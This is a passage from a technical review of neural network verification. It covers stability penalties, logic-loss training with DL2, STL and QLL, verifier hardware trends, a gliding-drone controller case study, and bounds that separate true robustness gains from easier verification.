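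By the stopping rule above, a weight of 0.002 is much too high. The network trained with naive bounds is a better compromise. Its verified rate is only 1.4 points lower, its test accuracy is 5.7 points higher, and verification takes slightly less time in total because building the constraints is faster. One could also keep the control and give the verifier more time. The verifier left 2,637 images undecided, so giving each an hour would take up to 110 days on one eight-core machine, or 11 days on ten machines, and some would probably still time out.

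The trade-off was even worse at the smaller radius, 2/255. The penalty with improved bounds lowered test accuracy by 3.5 points and raised the verified rate by only 0.4 points, from 45.53% to 45.93%. With naive bounds, the timeout rate fell below 1%, but the verified rate also fell, to 44.44%. The control had timed out on only 4.7% of images, so faster verification could help little, and the loss of accuracy and robustness outweighed that gain.

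The penalty reduced accuracy only a little on MNIST but a lot on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues suggest that most networks have spare capacity, so they can lose unstable ReLUs without losing accuracy, but that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs. This seems plausible, though they didn't test it by training networks of several sizes at matched penalties.

The RS loss weight needs a new sweep when the architecture changes, because a larger network can bring the timeouts back. Xiao trained a three-layer and a six-layer network with the RS loss on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The six-layer network had slightly higher accuracy under attack, 93.25% against 92.05%, but the verifier proved only 59.60% of images robust for it, against 80.68% for the three-layer network. The verifier timed out on 24.1% of images for the larger network and 1.0% for the smaller. The larger network had two and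 a half times as many unstable ReLUs, and its training used the naive bounds. It may also have used a weight chosen for the smaller network, since the paper lists only one weight per dataset and radius.

These MNIST results also show that attack accuracy can overstate robustness. On the smaller network, the verifier found counterexamples (or misclassifications) for 18.3% of images, while the gradient attack succeeded on only 8.0%. If the attack misses that many violations, attack accuracy can stay flat across a sweep while robustness falls. Plotting the verifier's refutations alongside it would reveal the drop.

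By 2026, other training methods had overtaken Xiao's CIFAR-10 result at 8/255. Ladner and colleagues describe a network from Kaulen's benchmark, produced by certified training, that classifies 57.19% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 35.49% of images robust and timed out on 1.34%. The network and verifier differ from Xiao's, and the time limit was 1,000 seconds, so this isn't a test of the RS loss. But a new project at this radius should compare its penalised network with one produced by certified training, as well as with an unpenalised control.

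### From linear programs to bound propagation on a GPU

Xiao's team ran their MILP verifier on eight CPU cores and expected their method to speed up any exact verifier, especially MILP-based ones. The hardware used for verification has changed since then. Kaulen and colleagues list three of the seven ranked tools in the 2025 competition, including third-placed PyRAT, as running on the machine without a GPU. In 2026, the top eight tools all used a machine with a GPU.

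A verifier that uses bound propagation doesn't need to solve linear programs for the ReLUs, so it should avoid most of the build time in the 2018 experiments. The control benefits as much as the penalised network, so the penalty loses most of the time saving it had in this step.

The savings in branching should carry over better, because α,β-CROWN also splits on unstable ReLUs, but the running time may not fall in proportion. A graphics processor can bound many cases at once, so halving the number of cases might barely change the running time if they all fit in one batch to begin with. The penalty should help most on hard queries, which have far more cases than fit in one batch.

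On easy queries, start-up time can hide the saving. Ladner and colleagues timed each tool on a trivial network and measured 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN, 7.5 for PyRAT and 3.2 for NeuralSAT. If α,β-CROWN had the same solve times as Xiao's verifier, 6.43 seconds for the control and 0.49 with the penalty, restarting it for every image would bring the totals to about 12.0 and 6.1 seconds. The speedup would fall from 13-fold to twofold. Keeping the tool loaded between queries avoids most of this overhead.

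The 2018 solve times are a better guide for tools that still rely on MILP, as α,β-CROWN does for smaller networks. Vibecheck, which placed second, also uses MILP, combined with branching on a graphics processor. Tsay's 2026 savings also came from a MILP solver, but not on robustness queries.

A better verifier can also leave less time for the penalty to save. Kaulen and colleagues report that the Clip-and-Verify update to α,β-CROWN cut both problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles down. Because an update like this also speeds up verification of the control network, the ratio between the two networks' running times could shrink even if the penalty stabilises as many ReLUs as before.

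The experiments with grafting and the consistency loss, and the TACAS 2024 comparison by Xu's team, provide direct evidence that stability helps α,β-CROWN, but they all predate the Clip-and-Verify update. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe for 2026 compares a pruned network, or one trained with a stability penalty, with a matching control, so the recent evidence on graphics processors is indirect.

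The ReluSplitter benchmark is the closest thing to a controlled test, because it contains both original networks and their destabilised versions. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 queries, while NeuralSAT decided 108, PyRAT 94 and the branch-free baseline SuperSimple 52. So the extra unstable ReLUs didn't stop the two strongest tools from finishing. They may still have slowed those tools down, but the totals can't show this because they combine original and rewritten networks, and the rewritten ones had three times the time limit. The organisers publish every tool's result files, so someone could compare each original query with its rewritten version and measure any slowdown.

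The CORA team's benchmark tests more directly whether training can make verification fast. Its networks all have seven layers of 250 ReLUs and were trained on three datasets, using standard training, certified training on interval bounds, or a method that propagates whole sets of inputs. The time limit averages 30 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN proved 25 of the 180 properties, refuted 127 and left 28 undecided. SuperSimple proved 21 and refuted 126. Branching thus added very few proofs, and most of the properties were false. The published totals combine the three training methods, so we can't tell from them which one made verification easier.

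### Do scattered zeros still help?

Setting small weights to zero sped up Xiao's MILP verifier, but it should barely speed up bound propagation on a GPU unless the code uses sparse-matrix routines. Scattered zeros could still help when a tool passes constraints to Gurobi, as NeuralSAT does for its linear programs.

Two of the 2026 benchmarks contain networks with sparse or L1-penalised weights, but neither shows whether sparsity makes verification easier. The TLL benchmark uses two-input networks whose weight matrices contain many zeros by construction. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each decided all 32 queries, but splitting the input region is easy with only two inputs, so sparsity may not explain the result. The benchmark also has no dense networks for comparison. The other benchmark uses a YOLO object detector that the α,β-CROWN team trained with an L1 penalty. Their tool proved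 66 of its 72 properties, but there is no version trained without the penalty to compare it with.

An easy, direct test would be to time the verifier on the same network just before and just after setting the smallest weights to zero, as Xiao's team did in 2018. If the number of unstable ReLUs and the accuracy stay the same, any change in time comes from the zeros. If the time doesn't change, removing whole ReLUs is the better option, because it makes the matrices smaller for any verifier.

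### Stable ReLUs in networks trained in different ways

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, measured how the training method affects stability. They studied a shortcut for answering many related queries about one image, such as whether the classification survives changes to different sets of pixels. After proving one query, the verifier stores a template, which is a region of values at some inner layer from which it has proved that the output is always correct. If a later query's region at that layer lies inside the template, the verifier can stop there.

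If a template contains a query's region, every ReLU that is unstable for the query is also unstable for the template. Suppose ten queries each have ten unstable ReLUs in a layer of 200. If the ten are the same for every query, a template for all the queries can have as few as ten unstable ReLUs. If no two queries share an unstable ReLU, the template has at least 100, and the bounds on the output will probably be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore measure "jointly stable neurons", the share of a layer's ReLUs that are stable in at least a given fraction of the queries.

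One experiment compared networks with seven layers of 200 ReLUs, trained in six ways on MNIST and on CIFAR-10: standard training, adversarial training and four methods that use certified bounds. For each network, it used 100 images and 1,000 queries per image, each of which changed between 1 and 30 random pixels. In nearly all the networks, joint stability in the first layer dropped quickly as a ReLU was required to be stable in more of the queries. It held up better in later layers. Templates generally covered more queries in the networks trained with certified bounds, but coverage varied among these methods. On MNIST, a template at the second layer covered roughly 80% of queries for TAPS and less than 60% for CPD.

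High stability didn't always make templates useful. On CIFAR-10, the networks with standard and adversarial training had many jointly stable ReLUs in their early layers, but templates at those layers covered few queries. A ReLU is stable as long as its input keeps the same sign, but a template has to contain the input's whole range. For example, a ReLU whose input runs from 1 to 2 in one query and from 5 to 6 in another is stable in both, but a template for both must cover 1 to 6.

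The time saved also depends on where in the network the verifier can stop. If each layer takes equally long, as Das and colleagues assume, a template after layer k of L that covers a share ρ of the queries saves at most ρ(L − k)/L of the time. With seven layers and 80% coverage, this is 57% after the second layer and 23% after the fifth, before subtracting the time to build and check the templates. On larger sets of queries, an existing policy with one template at each of two fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times faster on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. Their tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample queries per image and uses templates only where they seem likely to save time. It was up to 2.10 times faster than verification without templates, and at worst about 4% slower.

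These experiments show that joint stability varies with the training method. They don't indicate how much time the RS loss would save on α,β-CROWN, because none of them used a stability penalty or pruning, and the verifiers never branched.

A trial on about 200 images would also be a good check on a stability penalty before committing to it. The trial should use the same images, time limit and hardware for the control and the penalised network, and include the verifier's own count of unstable ReLUs for each. It helps to record start-up, bounding and branching times separately, and the number of cases the verifier examined. If the number of cases falls but the total time doesn't, start-up or bounding takes up most of the time and a heavier penalty won't help much. If the number of unstable ReLUs falls but the number of cases doesn't, the penalty has probably stabilised ReLUs on which the verifier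 rarely needed to branch.

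## Training with a logic loss and a regulariser together

Logic losses and stability penalties address different reasons for a failed proof. Both are terms in a training loss, so one can add them together, along with an L1 term for sparsity:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · (logic loss at the worst input found in R) + β · (sum of the stability penalties over R) + μ · (sum of |w| over all weights w)

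Here R is the input region the property covers, and λ, β and μ set the strengths of the added terms. The stability penalty can be the RS loss or Tsay's distance penalty.

None of the experiments discussed so far used all four terms. Flinkow and colleagues trained their QLL, DL2 and STL networks with the first two, and their only regulariser was ordinary weight decay of 10⁻⁴. Xiao and colleagues combined the RS loss with an L1 term, but they trained for robustness, using the prediction loss at the worst input instead of a logic loss. There are measurements for each part, but the case for combining them rests mostly on derivations and small examples.

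### One training step

1. Compute the prediction loss on a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, start from a random point in R, move it in the direction that raises the logic loss, and clip it back into R if it leaves. Repeat this, and keep the point with the highest loss.
3. Compute l and u for every ReLU over the whole of R with interval arithmetic, and compute the stability penalty from them.
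4. Add up the absolute values of the weights.
5. Multiply each term by its weight, differentiate the total with respect to the network's weights while holding the worst inputs fixed, and update the weights.

The search in step 2 takes most of the time. For MNIST, Flinkow's team used 20 gradient steps and two restarts, or about 40 forward and backward passes per batch. Naive interval bounds need little computation by comparison.

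The search in step 2 can underestimate the worst violation, and the interval bounds in step 3 can overestimate the range of a ReLU's input.

### The region the bounds must cover

A verifier computes pre-activation bounds over the region in the query, so the penalty should use bounds over the same region. In the three-ReLU network, ReLU(x + 2) is stable for x in [−1, 1]. If the property covers [−3, 1], x + 2 ranges from −1 to 3 and the ReLU is unstable. A distance penalty computed on the smaller interval would be zero for this ReLU, so it would not push training to stabilise the ReLU on the larger one.

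In robustness training, R is the ε-box around each training image, and the search and the bounds can both use it. Properties of controllers often cover much larger regions. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) extends logic-loss training to such properties by replacing the ε-box with a hyper-rectangle, a box with separate limits for each input. For example, one ACAS Xu property applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The remaining inputs can take any permitted value.

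Large regions make stability hard to reach. If rᵢ is half the width of the box along input i, a first-layer ReLU is stable when |z₀| is at least r₁|w₁| + r₂|w₂| + …. For inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, a property that covers the full range has rᵢ = 0.5, which is 50 times the half-width of a box with ε = 0.01. Stability over a large region also restricts the network more, because each ReLU that is stable over all of R is linear there and leaves the network less able to represent nonlinear functions, as in Tsay's surrogate models.

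One way around this is to cut R into smaller boxes and apply the penalty to each, so that a ReLU can be on in one box and off in another. The verifier would have to split the inputs the same way, which is practical only when the network has few inputs.

Not every region is a box, either. The 2025 framework's main example is a controller for a gliding drone that should follow the line y = −x, where x is its horizontal position and y its height. One property concerns points at least 2 metres above the line. These fill about half of the permitted range of positions, but the smallest box around them fills 96% of it, so interval bounds on that box also cover many points the property doesn't apply to. Cutting the region into narrow strips along x would remove most of the excess.

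Flinkow and colleagues get a box by using the training example's horizontal position in the condition. For an example at x = 40, the condition "2 metres above the line" becomes y ≥ −38. But their published formula lets the tested input's x vary, so the box also contains the point x = 0.5, y = −38, which is far below the line. The property then requires the drone to pitch down there, when it should pitch up. Fixing x at the example's position would avoid this, and the code may do so.

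### Balancing the weights

Choosing even one weight by trial and error takes many training runs. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, tried 15 values of λ for each dataset, property and logic. The best value for DL2 was 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on a dataset of traffic signs, where the property was also different. Accuracy and constraint satisfaction varied irregularly as λ increased, and short training runs did not predict the results of long ones. Trying every combination of 15 values each for λ, β and μ would take 3,375 runs.

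Gradient-norm balancing sets the weight automatically. In the QLL experiments, Flinkow and colleagues used

λ = α · ‖gradient of the prediction loss‖ / ‖gradient of the logic loss‖

with α = 0.5. If the two norms are 2 and 0.1, then λ = 10, and the weighted logic gradient has norm 1, half that of the prediction gradient. As training changes the norms, λ changes with them. This also makes it fairer to compare logics whose losses have different scales, since no logic gains an advantage just from producing larger numbers.

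Keeping α below 1 protects the prediction loss. Even if the logic gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to the prediction gradient, it can cancel only half of it when α = 0.5, so a small enough gradient step still lowers the prediction loss. If all three added terms had α = 0.5, they could together outweigh the prediction gradient by 1.5 to 1. To keep the guarantee, the three values of α must add up to less than 1. (The guarantee is for plain gradient descent. The optimiser in these experiments, AdamW, rescales the step for each weight, so it holds only roughly.)

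Balancing works less well when a gradient is close to zero. Once every constraint in a batch holds, the DL2 gradient is exactly zero and the formula for λ divides by zero. Shortly before that, λ can become very large, so the code needs an upper limit on λ. Balancing also keeps the stability penalty's overall effect equally strong when only a few ReLUs remain unstable, and those may be the ones the network needs in both states. It is probably safer to balance only the logic loss and choose β with a sweep.

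Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, object to weighted sums of losses in general, because the result depends heavily on the weights and can be poor when the losses conflict. They divide the squared logic loss by a variance estimated from the loss during training, so λ doesn't have to be set by hand. But if a network can't be both accurate and stable, the weights still determine how much of each is lost, even when a rule sets them automatically.

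### When the penalty and the property disagree

The three-ReLU network shows how the terms can conflict. For x in [−1, 1], the output

y = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(x − 3) − ReLU(2x)

is never below 1. The property y ≥ 0 holds everywhere, so the DL2 loss, max(0, −y), is zero. But ReLU(2x) is unstable, so the stability penalty is not zero. Suppose training can change only the bias b of this ReLU, making it ReLU(2x + b):

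| b | Range of 2x + b | Status | Lowest y | DL2 loss | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 to 0 | stable, off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 to 2 | unstable | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | unstable | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | stable, on | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Shifting the bias by −2 turns the ReLU off. The output becomes x + 2, which is still at least 1. Shifting it by +2 turns the ReLU on and gives y = −x, which again breaks the property. In both cases the distance penalty is 0 and the RS loss is −0.76. At b = 0, the distance penalty favours neither direction because the bounds are equally far from zero, and the RS loss favours neither because its gradient with respect to b is zero.

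Adding the DL2 loss doesn't fully solve this. Suppose b starts slightly above zero, perhaps because of noise in training. The distance penalty then raises b, and the DL2 loss has no effect until b passes 1, where the property starts to fail. From there the DL2 loss pulls b down with strength λ while the penalty pushes it up with strength β. If λ is larger, b stops at 1, where the ReLU is still unstable and the property holds with no margin. If β is larger, b rises to 2, and the verifier quickly finds a counterexample. Neither path leads to b = −2, where both losses are zero.

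STL and QLL translate y ≥ 0 into the loss −y, without cutting it off at zero. For b between 0 and 2, the lowest output is 1 − b, so the logic loss lowers b from the start. If λ is larger than β, b falls below zero, and the penalty then reduces it to −2.

In a real network, the prediction loss and thousands of other weights also affect the final value of b, so this exact trap may be rare. But the example is a reason to prefer a loss without a cut-off when using a stability penalty, and to watch the logic loss while increasing β. If the number of unstable ReLUs falls and the logic loss rises, training is stabilising some ReLUs in the wrong state.

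### How a logic loss can make verification easier by itself

Training on worst inputs has an effect similar to an L1 penalty. For a linear network this is easy to derive. Let f(x) = w·x + c, and let each input change by at most ε. The output rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε. Each input then adds ε|wᵢ| to the output, so for every x′ in the box,

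f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The lowest output is f(x) − ε‖w‖₁ for the same reason. If the property is f(x′) ≥ 0 and the logic loss is −f, its value at the worst input is −f(x) + ε‖w‖₁. The second part is an L1 penalty with strength ε, or λε in the total loss.

The DL2 loss is max(0, ε‖w‖₁ − f(x)), which has the same L1 part only while the property fails somewhere in the box. Once f(x) exceeds ε‖w‖₁, the gradient is zero and the loss no longer shrinks the weights.

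In a ReLU network the derivation applies only where all the ReLUs are stable, because the network is linear there. The penalised quantity is then the sum of the absolute slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. Training can lower this sum by shrinking the last layer, which leaves the bounds on every ReLU unchanged. So the derivation gives a reason to expect smaller slopes, but not necessarily more stable ReLUs or more zero weights. Measurements suggest the effect is too weak to replace an explicit penalty. In the adversarially trained MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues, adding an L1 term still removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs.

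A logic loss can also make verification easier by widening the margin. DL2 stops widening it once the property holds at the points the search finds, but STL and QLL continue to reward a higher output.

The cut-off also affects the search. If the search on the three-ReLU network with b = 1.5 starts at x = 0, the output is 0.5, so the DL2 loss and its gradient are both zero. The search doesn't move, and it misses the violation at x = 1, where the output is −0.5. With the loss −y, the gradient leads straight to x = 1. Random restarts help when the network has one input, because a quarter of the interval violates the property. They help much less with 784 inputs, where the violations may fill a tiny part of the box.

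Flinkow and colleagues tested a property that isolates this difference fairly well. It requires the score of the correct class to stay above a fixed threshold, so it contains no "and" or "or", and the three losses differ only in DL2's cut-off. The verifier proved the property far more often for the STL and QLL networks than for the DL2 ones. They suggest that STL and QLL did better because their gradients are non-zero and their range better matches that of the prediction loss. They did not report margins or count unstable ReLUs, so the result is consistent with the argument about margins but does not confirm it.

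A larger margin doesn't always help verification, though. If training doubles the weights of the last layer, it doubles the output and the margin for y ≥ 0, but also the slack in the verifier's bounds. In the original three-ReLU network, the lowest output would rise from 1 to 2 while the interval bound fell from −1 to −2. A loss that always rewards a higher output would fall, even though the property would be no easier to prove. The margin should therefore be compared with the width of the output bounds or the size of the network's slopes.

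### Satisfying a constraint without learning anything useful

A logic loss measures only whether the formula holds, so a network may learn to satisfy the formula in an unhelpful way. Li and colleagues removed the labels from all images of a 6 in the MNIST training set and instead gave the network the rule that if an image rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, then the image is a 6. On test images of a 6, the network trained with DL2 satisfied the rule 91.3% of the time but never predicted 6. It had learned not to classify the rotated images as 9, which makes the "if" part false and the rule true.

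The DL2 formula helps explain this. DL2 rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B", and it multiplies the two losses for "or". The gradient with respect to one loss is then the value of the other. If the loss for "not A" is 0.2 and the loss for "B" is 0.9, the gradient is 0.9 for "not A" and 0.2 for "B", so the alternative that is already closer to being true gets the larger gradient. In this task the network had no labelled 6s, so "B" started far from true.

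Li and colleagues replace the product with a weighted average and learn the weights during training. Their network satisfied the rule 98.9% of the time and predicted 6 on 97.7% of these images. Its overall accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 89.3% with DL2.

This shortcut only works when the "if" part of the property depends on the network's output. In most verification properties, the "if" part concerns only the inputs, so training can't change it. But other shortcuts are possible. For example, the ACAS Xu property above requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, and a network could satisfy it by giving one other advisory a higher score everywhere in the region.

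A network can satisfy the drone properties even more simply, by always outputting 0.187 and never steering. The properties require the controller's output to be at least 0.187 when the drone is far above the line, at most 0.187 in certain fast dives, between 0.184 and 0.19 near the line, and not too sensitive to the controller's inputs.

The regularisers make this worse. A constant network can have all its weights at zero, so the L1 term is zero, and its ReLUs never switch, so the distance penalty is zero too. The logic loss and both regularisers can then all be low for the same useless network, and only the prediction loss penalises it. This is a good reason to report prediction error next to the verified rate, and to include a constant network as a baseline. If the constant network passes verification, a high verified rate is weak evidence that the other networks steer well.

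### The gliding drone

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, ran verifiers on neural network controllers for a gliding drone shaped like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The network receives six readings (two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and two positions) and sets the drone's centre of mass every half second. It learned from 216 examples recorded during nine simulated flights under a conventional controller.

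Flinkow and colleagues had already trained similar networks with logic losses and attacked them with a gradient search, but had not verified them. For the property about points far above the line, DL2 training raised attack accuracy from 34.4% to 98.4% and prediction error from 3% to 5.5% of the output range. For the property that limits sensitivity, attack accuracy rose from 0% to 71.9% and the error reached 15%. Each attack accuracy is a rounded multiple of 1/64, so the test set probably had only 64 points.

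Kessler's team compared an ordinary ("naive") network, an adversarially trained one, and networks trained with DL2 or Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic that uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". They used Marabou to find the smallest distance from the line, in metres, at which it could prove each property. The last column gives the distance beyond which there are no permitted inputs, calculated from the position ranges that Flinkow and colleagues list.

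| Property | Naive | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel | No inputs beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line: pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 | 45.91 |
| Below the line: pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 41.20 |

Kessler and colleagues say that distances this large make the guarantees useless in practice. Judging by the last column, five of the eight entries seem not to be guarantees at all. At 42 metres below the line there are no inputs left to check, so the second property holds for any network. The same is true of the naive network's 46 metres in the first row. The proofs at 27 and 30 metres cover real inputs, so training with either kind of loss improved the first property. But the DL2 and Gödel networks were trained with a threshold of 2 metres, and the proofs fall far short of that.

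The improvement in the first row probably comes more from a better controller than from faster verification. The naive and adversarial networks have only 11 ReLUs each, which allows at most 2,048 on/off patterns, so Marabou should rarely run out of time on them. A stability penalty would also have helped little here for the same reason.

All the tested networks gave the same result on each of two other properties. Marabou could not prove that the output stays intermediate near the line, but it proved the property about fast dives at every distance, even for the naive network. The second result is surprising because the baseline network of Flinkow and colleagues broke a similar property on every random input they tried. The networks differ, so both results may be right. The proof is still worth checking by asking the verifier to find any input that meets the property's "if" part, because the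 property holds trivially if there is none.

The robustness results come closer to showing a change in verification difficulty. Kessler's team checked whether the output stays within L*/ε of its reference value when the scaled inputs change by at most ε. At ε = 0.01, the naive network's queries timed out at three of the four settings of L*. The adversarially trained network's queries finished at all four:

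| Allowed output change at ε = 0.01 | Naive | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | timed out | 0% proved |
| 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% proved |
| 0.1 | timed out | 92.5% proved |
| 1 | 100% proved | 100% proved |

The adversarial training in this study added the steepest slope found around each training point to the loss. For a linear network, that slope is exactly ‖w‖₁ when the input change is measured by its largest coordinate, so the L1 argument applies directly. The timeouts fit the idea that this training makes verification easier, but they come from one network of each kind. In the first row, the verifier finished without proving anything, so finishing more often did not mean more proofs.

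At smaller ε the two networks differed little. The outputs appear to be on a 0-to-1 scale, so 10 of the 16 combinations of ε and L* allow a change at least as large as the whole output range, and both networks score 100% on all ten. The check also seems to measure how well the network fits the data, not only its robustness. The published code compares the perturbed output with the recorded training output, so a point where the network fits the data badly can fail even if the network is perfectly smooth there. At ε = 0.0001 with an allowed change of 0.1, the naive network failed on 3.9% of points. Poor fit is a likelier cause than the slope of about 1,000 that these failures would otherwise require.

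Kessler and colleagues also used CORA, a tool that follows the network and the drone's equations of motion together. They varied only the drone's starting height, from 1.43 to 4.29 metres, and tried to prove that it would be within 2 metres of the line after 20 seconds. CORA proved this for the adversarially trained network but not for the naive one. Because CORA overestimates the set of positions the drone can reach, the naive network may still meet this target despite the failed proof. Some of these runs took more than eight hours, even with only the height varying. Kessler and colleagues note that the adversarially trained network may simply have fitted the training data better, and recommend comparing networks with equal prediction error.

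## Judging how much of a reported gain comes from easier verification

One network can have a higher verified rate than another because it satisfies the property on more inputs, or because the verifier times out less often. The verified rate alone can't separate these causes, but the full set of verdicts limits how much of the difference each can explain.

### Bounds on the true gain

Let V be the share of queries the verifier proves, U the share it leaves unknown, and T the share for which the property is true. Only the unknown queries are in doubt, so T lies between V and V + U. Now suppose network A has a higher verified rate than network B. The true gain, T_A − T_B, is smallest if the property is false on all of A's unknown queries and true on all of B's. It is largest in the opposite case:

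V_A − (V_B + U_B) ≤ T_A − T_B ≤ (V_A + U_A) − V_B

To see where easier verification comes in, let m be the share of queries on which the property is true but the verifier fails to prove it. Then V = T − m, and

V_A − V_B = (T_A − T_B) + (m_B − m_A)

The first bracket is the true gain and the second is the part due to easier verification. Since m_B is at most U_B, easier verification can account for at most U_B points of A's lead. This makes U_B, the unknown share of the network with the lower verified rate, the most informative number. If U_B is zero, the whole lead is true gain. If the second bracket is negative, the lead understates the true gain.

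If the lower bound is negative, the lead may come entirely from easier verification. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, for example, the RS loss raised the verified rate by 13 points, but the true change in robustness could be anywhere from a 13-point drop to a 16-point gain.

The bounds require that both networks be checked on the same queries and that the verifier make no mistakes. They also hold for averages over random seeds, because they hold for each seed separately.

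### Applying the bounds to the QLL study

Flinkow and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with several logics, using five seeds for each, and gave Marabou 30 seconds per query. One property, for Fashion-MNIST, requires the true class of a clothing image to score at least as high as every footwear class throughout a box with ε = 0.1, and likewise for footwear images against clothing classes. A network may therefore confuse a shirt with a coat, but not with a sandal. The STL and QLL networks below use a hardness of 5, a setting that controls how closely "and" approximates the larger of two losses. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

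| | Verified | Unknown | Falsified | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no logic loss) | 19.0% | 1.8% | 79.2% | 19.0–20.8% |
| DL2 | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% | 31.0–67.6% |
| STL | 25.8% | 35.0% | 39.2% | 25.8–60.8% |
| QLL | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8% | 87.2–99.2% |

QLL's verified rate is 68.2 points higher than the baseline's. At least 66.4 of those points reflect a real difference in how often the property holds, because Marabou left few baseline queries undecided. QLL's verified rate is also 56.2 points higher than DL2's, but only 19.6 of those points are guaranteed to reflect a real difference. DL2 and STL can't be ranked because the ranges of their possible true rates overlap almost completely.

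The baseline has the fewest timeouts of the four, but it isn't necessarily the easiest to verify. The property is false for most of its queries, and Marabou usually finds a counterexample quickly. A network that breaks the property nearly everywhere can therefore have a low share of unknown results.

The baseline's verified rate is also suspiciously stable, at exactly 19.0% for all five seeds. This is probably because the property places no requirement on trousers and bags, which belong to neither group. If 19% of the tested images show one of these, every network automatically gets 19 percentage points. This doesn't affect the difference between two networks' verified rates, but it inflates each rate. On the remaining 81% of images, Marabou would then have proved the property for none of the baseline's queries, about 15% of DL2's and 84% of QLL's.

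The table below applies the bounds to three more properties. Strong classification robustness requires the true class's score to stay above a fixed threshold (0.7 on MNIST). Classification robustness requires that score to stay the highest. The dice property requires the network, given a photograph showing three faces of a die, to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces.

| | Lead in verified rate | True gain, at least | True gain, at most |
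|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing/footwear: QLL over baseline | 68.2 | 66.4 | 80.2 |
| Clothing/footwear: QLL over DL2 | 56.2 | 19.6 | 68.2 |
| Clothing/footwear: DL2 over baseline | 12.0 | 10.2 | 48.6 |
| MNIST strong robustness, ε = 0.1: QLL over baseline | 91.4 | 77.2 | 98.0 |
| MNIST strong robustness, ε = 0.1: QLL over DL2 | 69.2 | 40.0 | 75.8 |
| MNIST strong robustness, ε = 0.1: DL2 over baseline | 22.2 | 8.0 | 51.4 |
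| MNIST classification robustness, ε = 0.2: QLL over baseline | 46.0 | 46.0 | 76.0 |
| MNIST classification robustness, ε = 0.2: QLL over DL2 | 35.6 | 9.2 | 65.6 |
| Dice, ε = 4/255: QLL over baseline | 8.5 | 2.9 | 14.4 |
| Dice, ε = 4/255: STL over baseline | 4.4 | −1.2 | 8.8 |

For classification robustness, Marabou refuted every query on the baseline networks, so none of QLL's 46-point lead comes from easier verification. STL's small lead on the dice images could come entirely from easier verification. QLL's guaranteed gain on the dice images is also weak evidence, because the test set has only 68 photographs.

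Given the bounds, easier verification could explain up to 36.6 points of QLL's lead over DL2 on the clothing property and up to 29.2 points on strong robustness.

### A real gain on an easy property

Strong classification robustness has the largest guaranteed gain, but it is also the least demanding property. As the paper defines it, the network's raw score for the true class must stay above 0.7 everywhere in the box. Adding 100 to the bias of each of the ten outputs would almost certainly satisfy this without making the network any more robust. Every prediction would stay the same, and so would the usual prediction loss, which depends only on differences between scores.

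The same shift also makes the property easy to prove. The ReLUs behave as before, so the number of unstable ones doesn't change, but the margin grows by 100, so even loose bounds may now be enough. The property therefore holds more often and is easier to prove, for a reason that has nothing to do with robustness.

QLL and STL encourage this more strongly than DL2 because they have no cut-off. One could easily check how much of the gain comes from such a shift by subtracting the average of the ten scores from each score before verification. The check also works for comparisons between classes, which the subtraction leaves unchanged. The classification and clothing properties already depend only on such comparisons, so gains on them are better evidence of a useful change.

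### The spread between seeds

On the clothing property, the standard deviation across seeds is 12.3 points for QLL's verified rate and 11.7 points for its unknown share. Marabou refuted only 0.8% of QLL queries on average, so a seed with a low verified rate must have a high unknown share. For strong robustness on MNIST, the verified and unknown shares average 93.4% and 6.6%, each with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. These averages add up to 100%, so Marabou found no counterexample for any seed. The QLL networks therefore vary mainly in how many proofs Marabou finishes, and may all satisfy a given property about equally often.

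DL2 varies more, with standard deviations of 19.0 points for the verified rate and 11.8 for the unknown share, so the guaranteed gain of 19.6 points is uncertain. The gain's standard error over five seeds is between about 6 and 15 points, depending on whether DL2's verified and unknown shares tend to rise together or offset each other. Reporting the standard deviation of the falsified share would let readers calculate the standard error directly, since the lower bound depends only on V_A and the share of B's queries that the verifier refutes. The guaranteed gain over the baseline is much more certain, at 66.4 points with a standard error of about 6.

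The choice of images also adds some error. Nearly all the reported averages for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each network was tested on 100 images. If so, a single verified rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Comparisons between networks are more precise than this suggests, because every network was tested on the same images.

The hardness setting matters less than the seeds. Flinkow and colleagues tried four values on the clothing property, and QLL's verified rate ranged from 87.2% to 97.4%, always above DL2's upper bound of 67.6%. QLL's guaranteed lead is 19.6 points at the lowest rate and 29.8 at the highest. They quote the highest rate in the paper's introduction, but DL2 has no comparable setting to choose after seeing the results.

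### Narrowing the range with a stronger attack

Each counterexample that a gradient search finds removes one query from the unknown group. How much this helps depends on the loss that the search follows. Flinkow and colleagues attacked each network twice, once using the loss of the logic it was trained with and once using the QLL loss:

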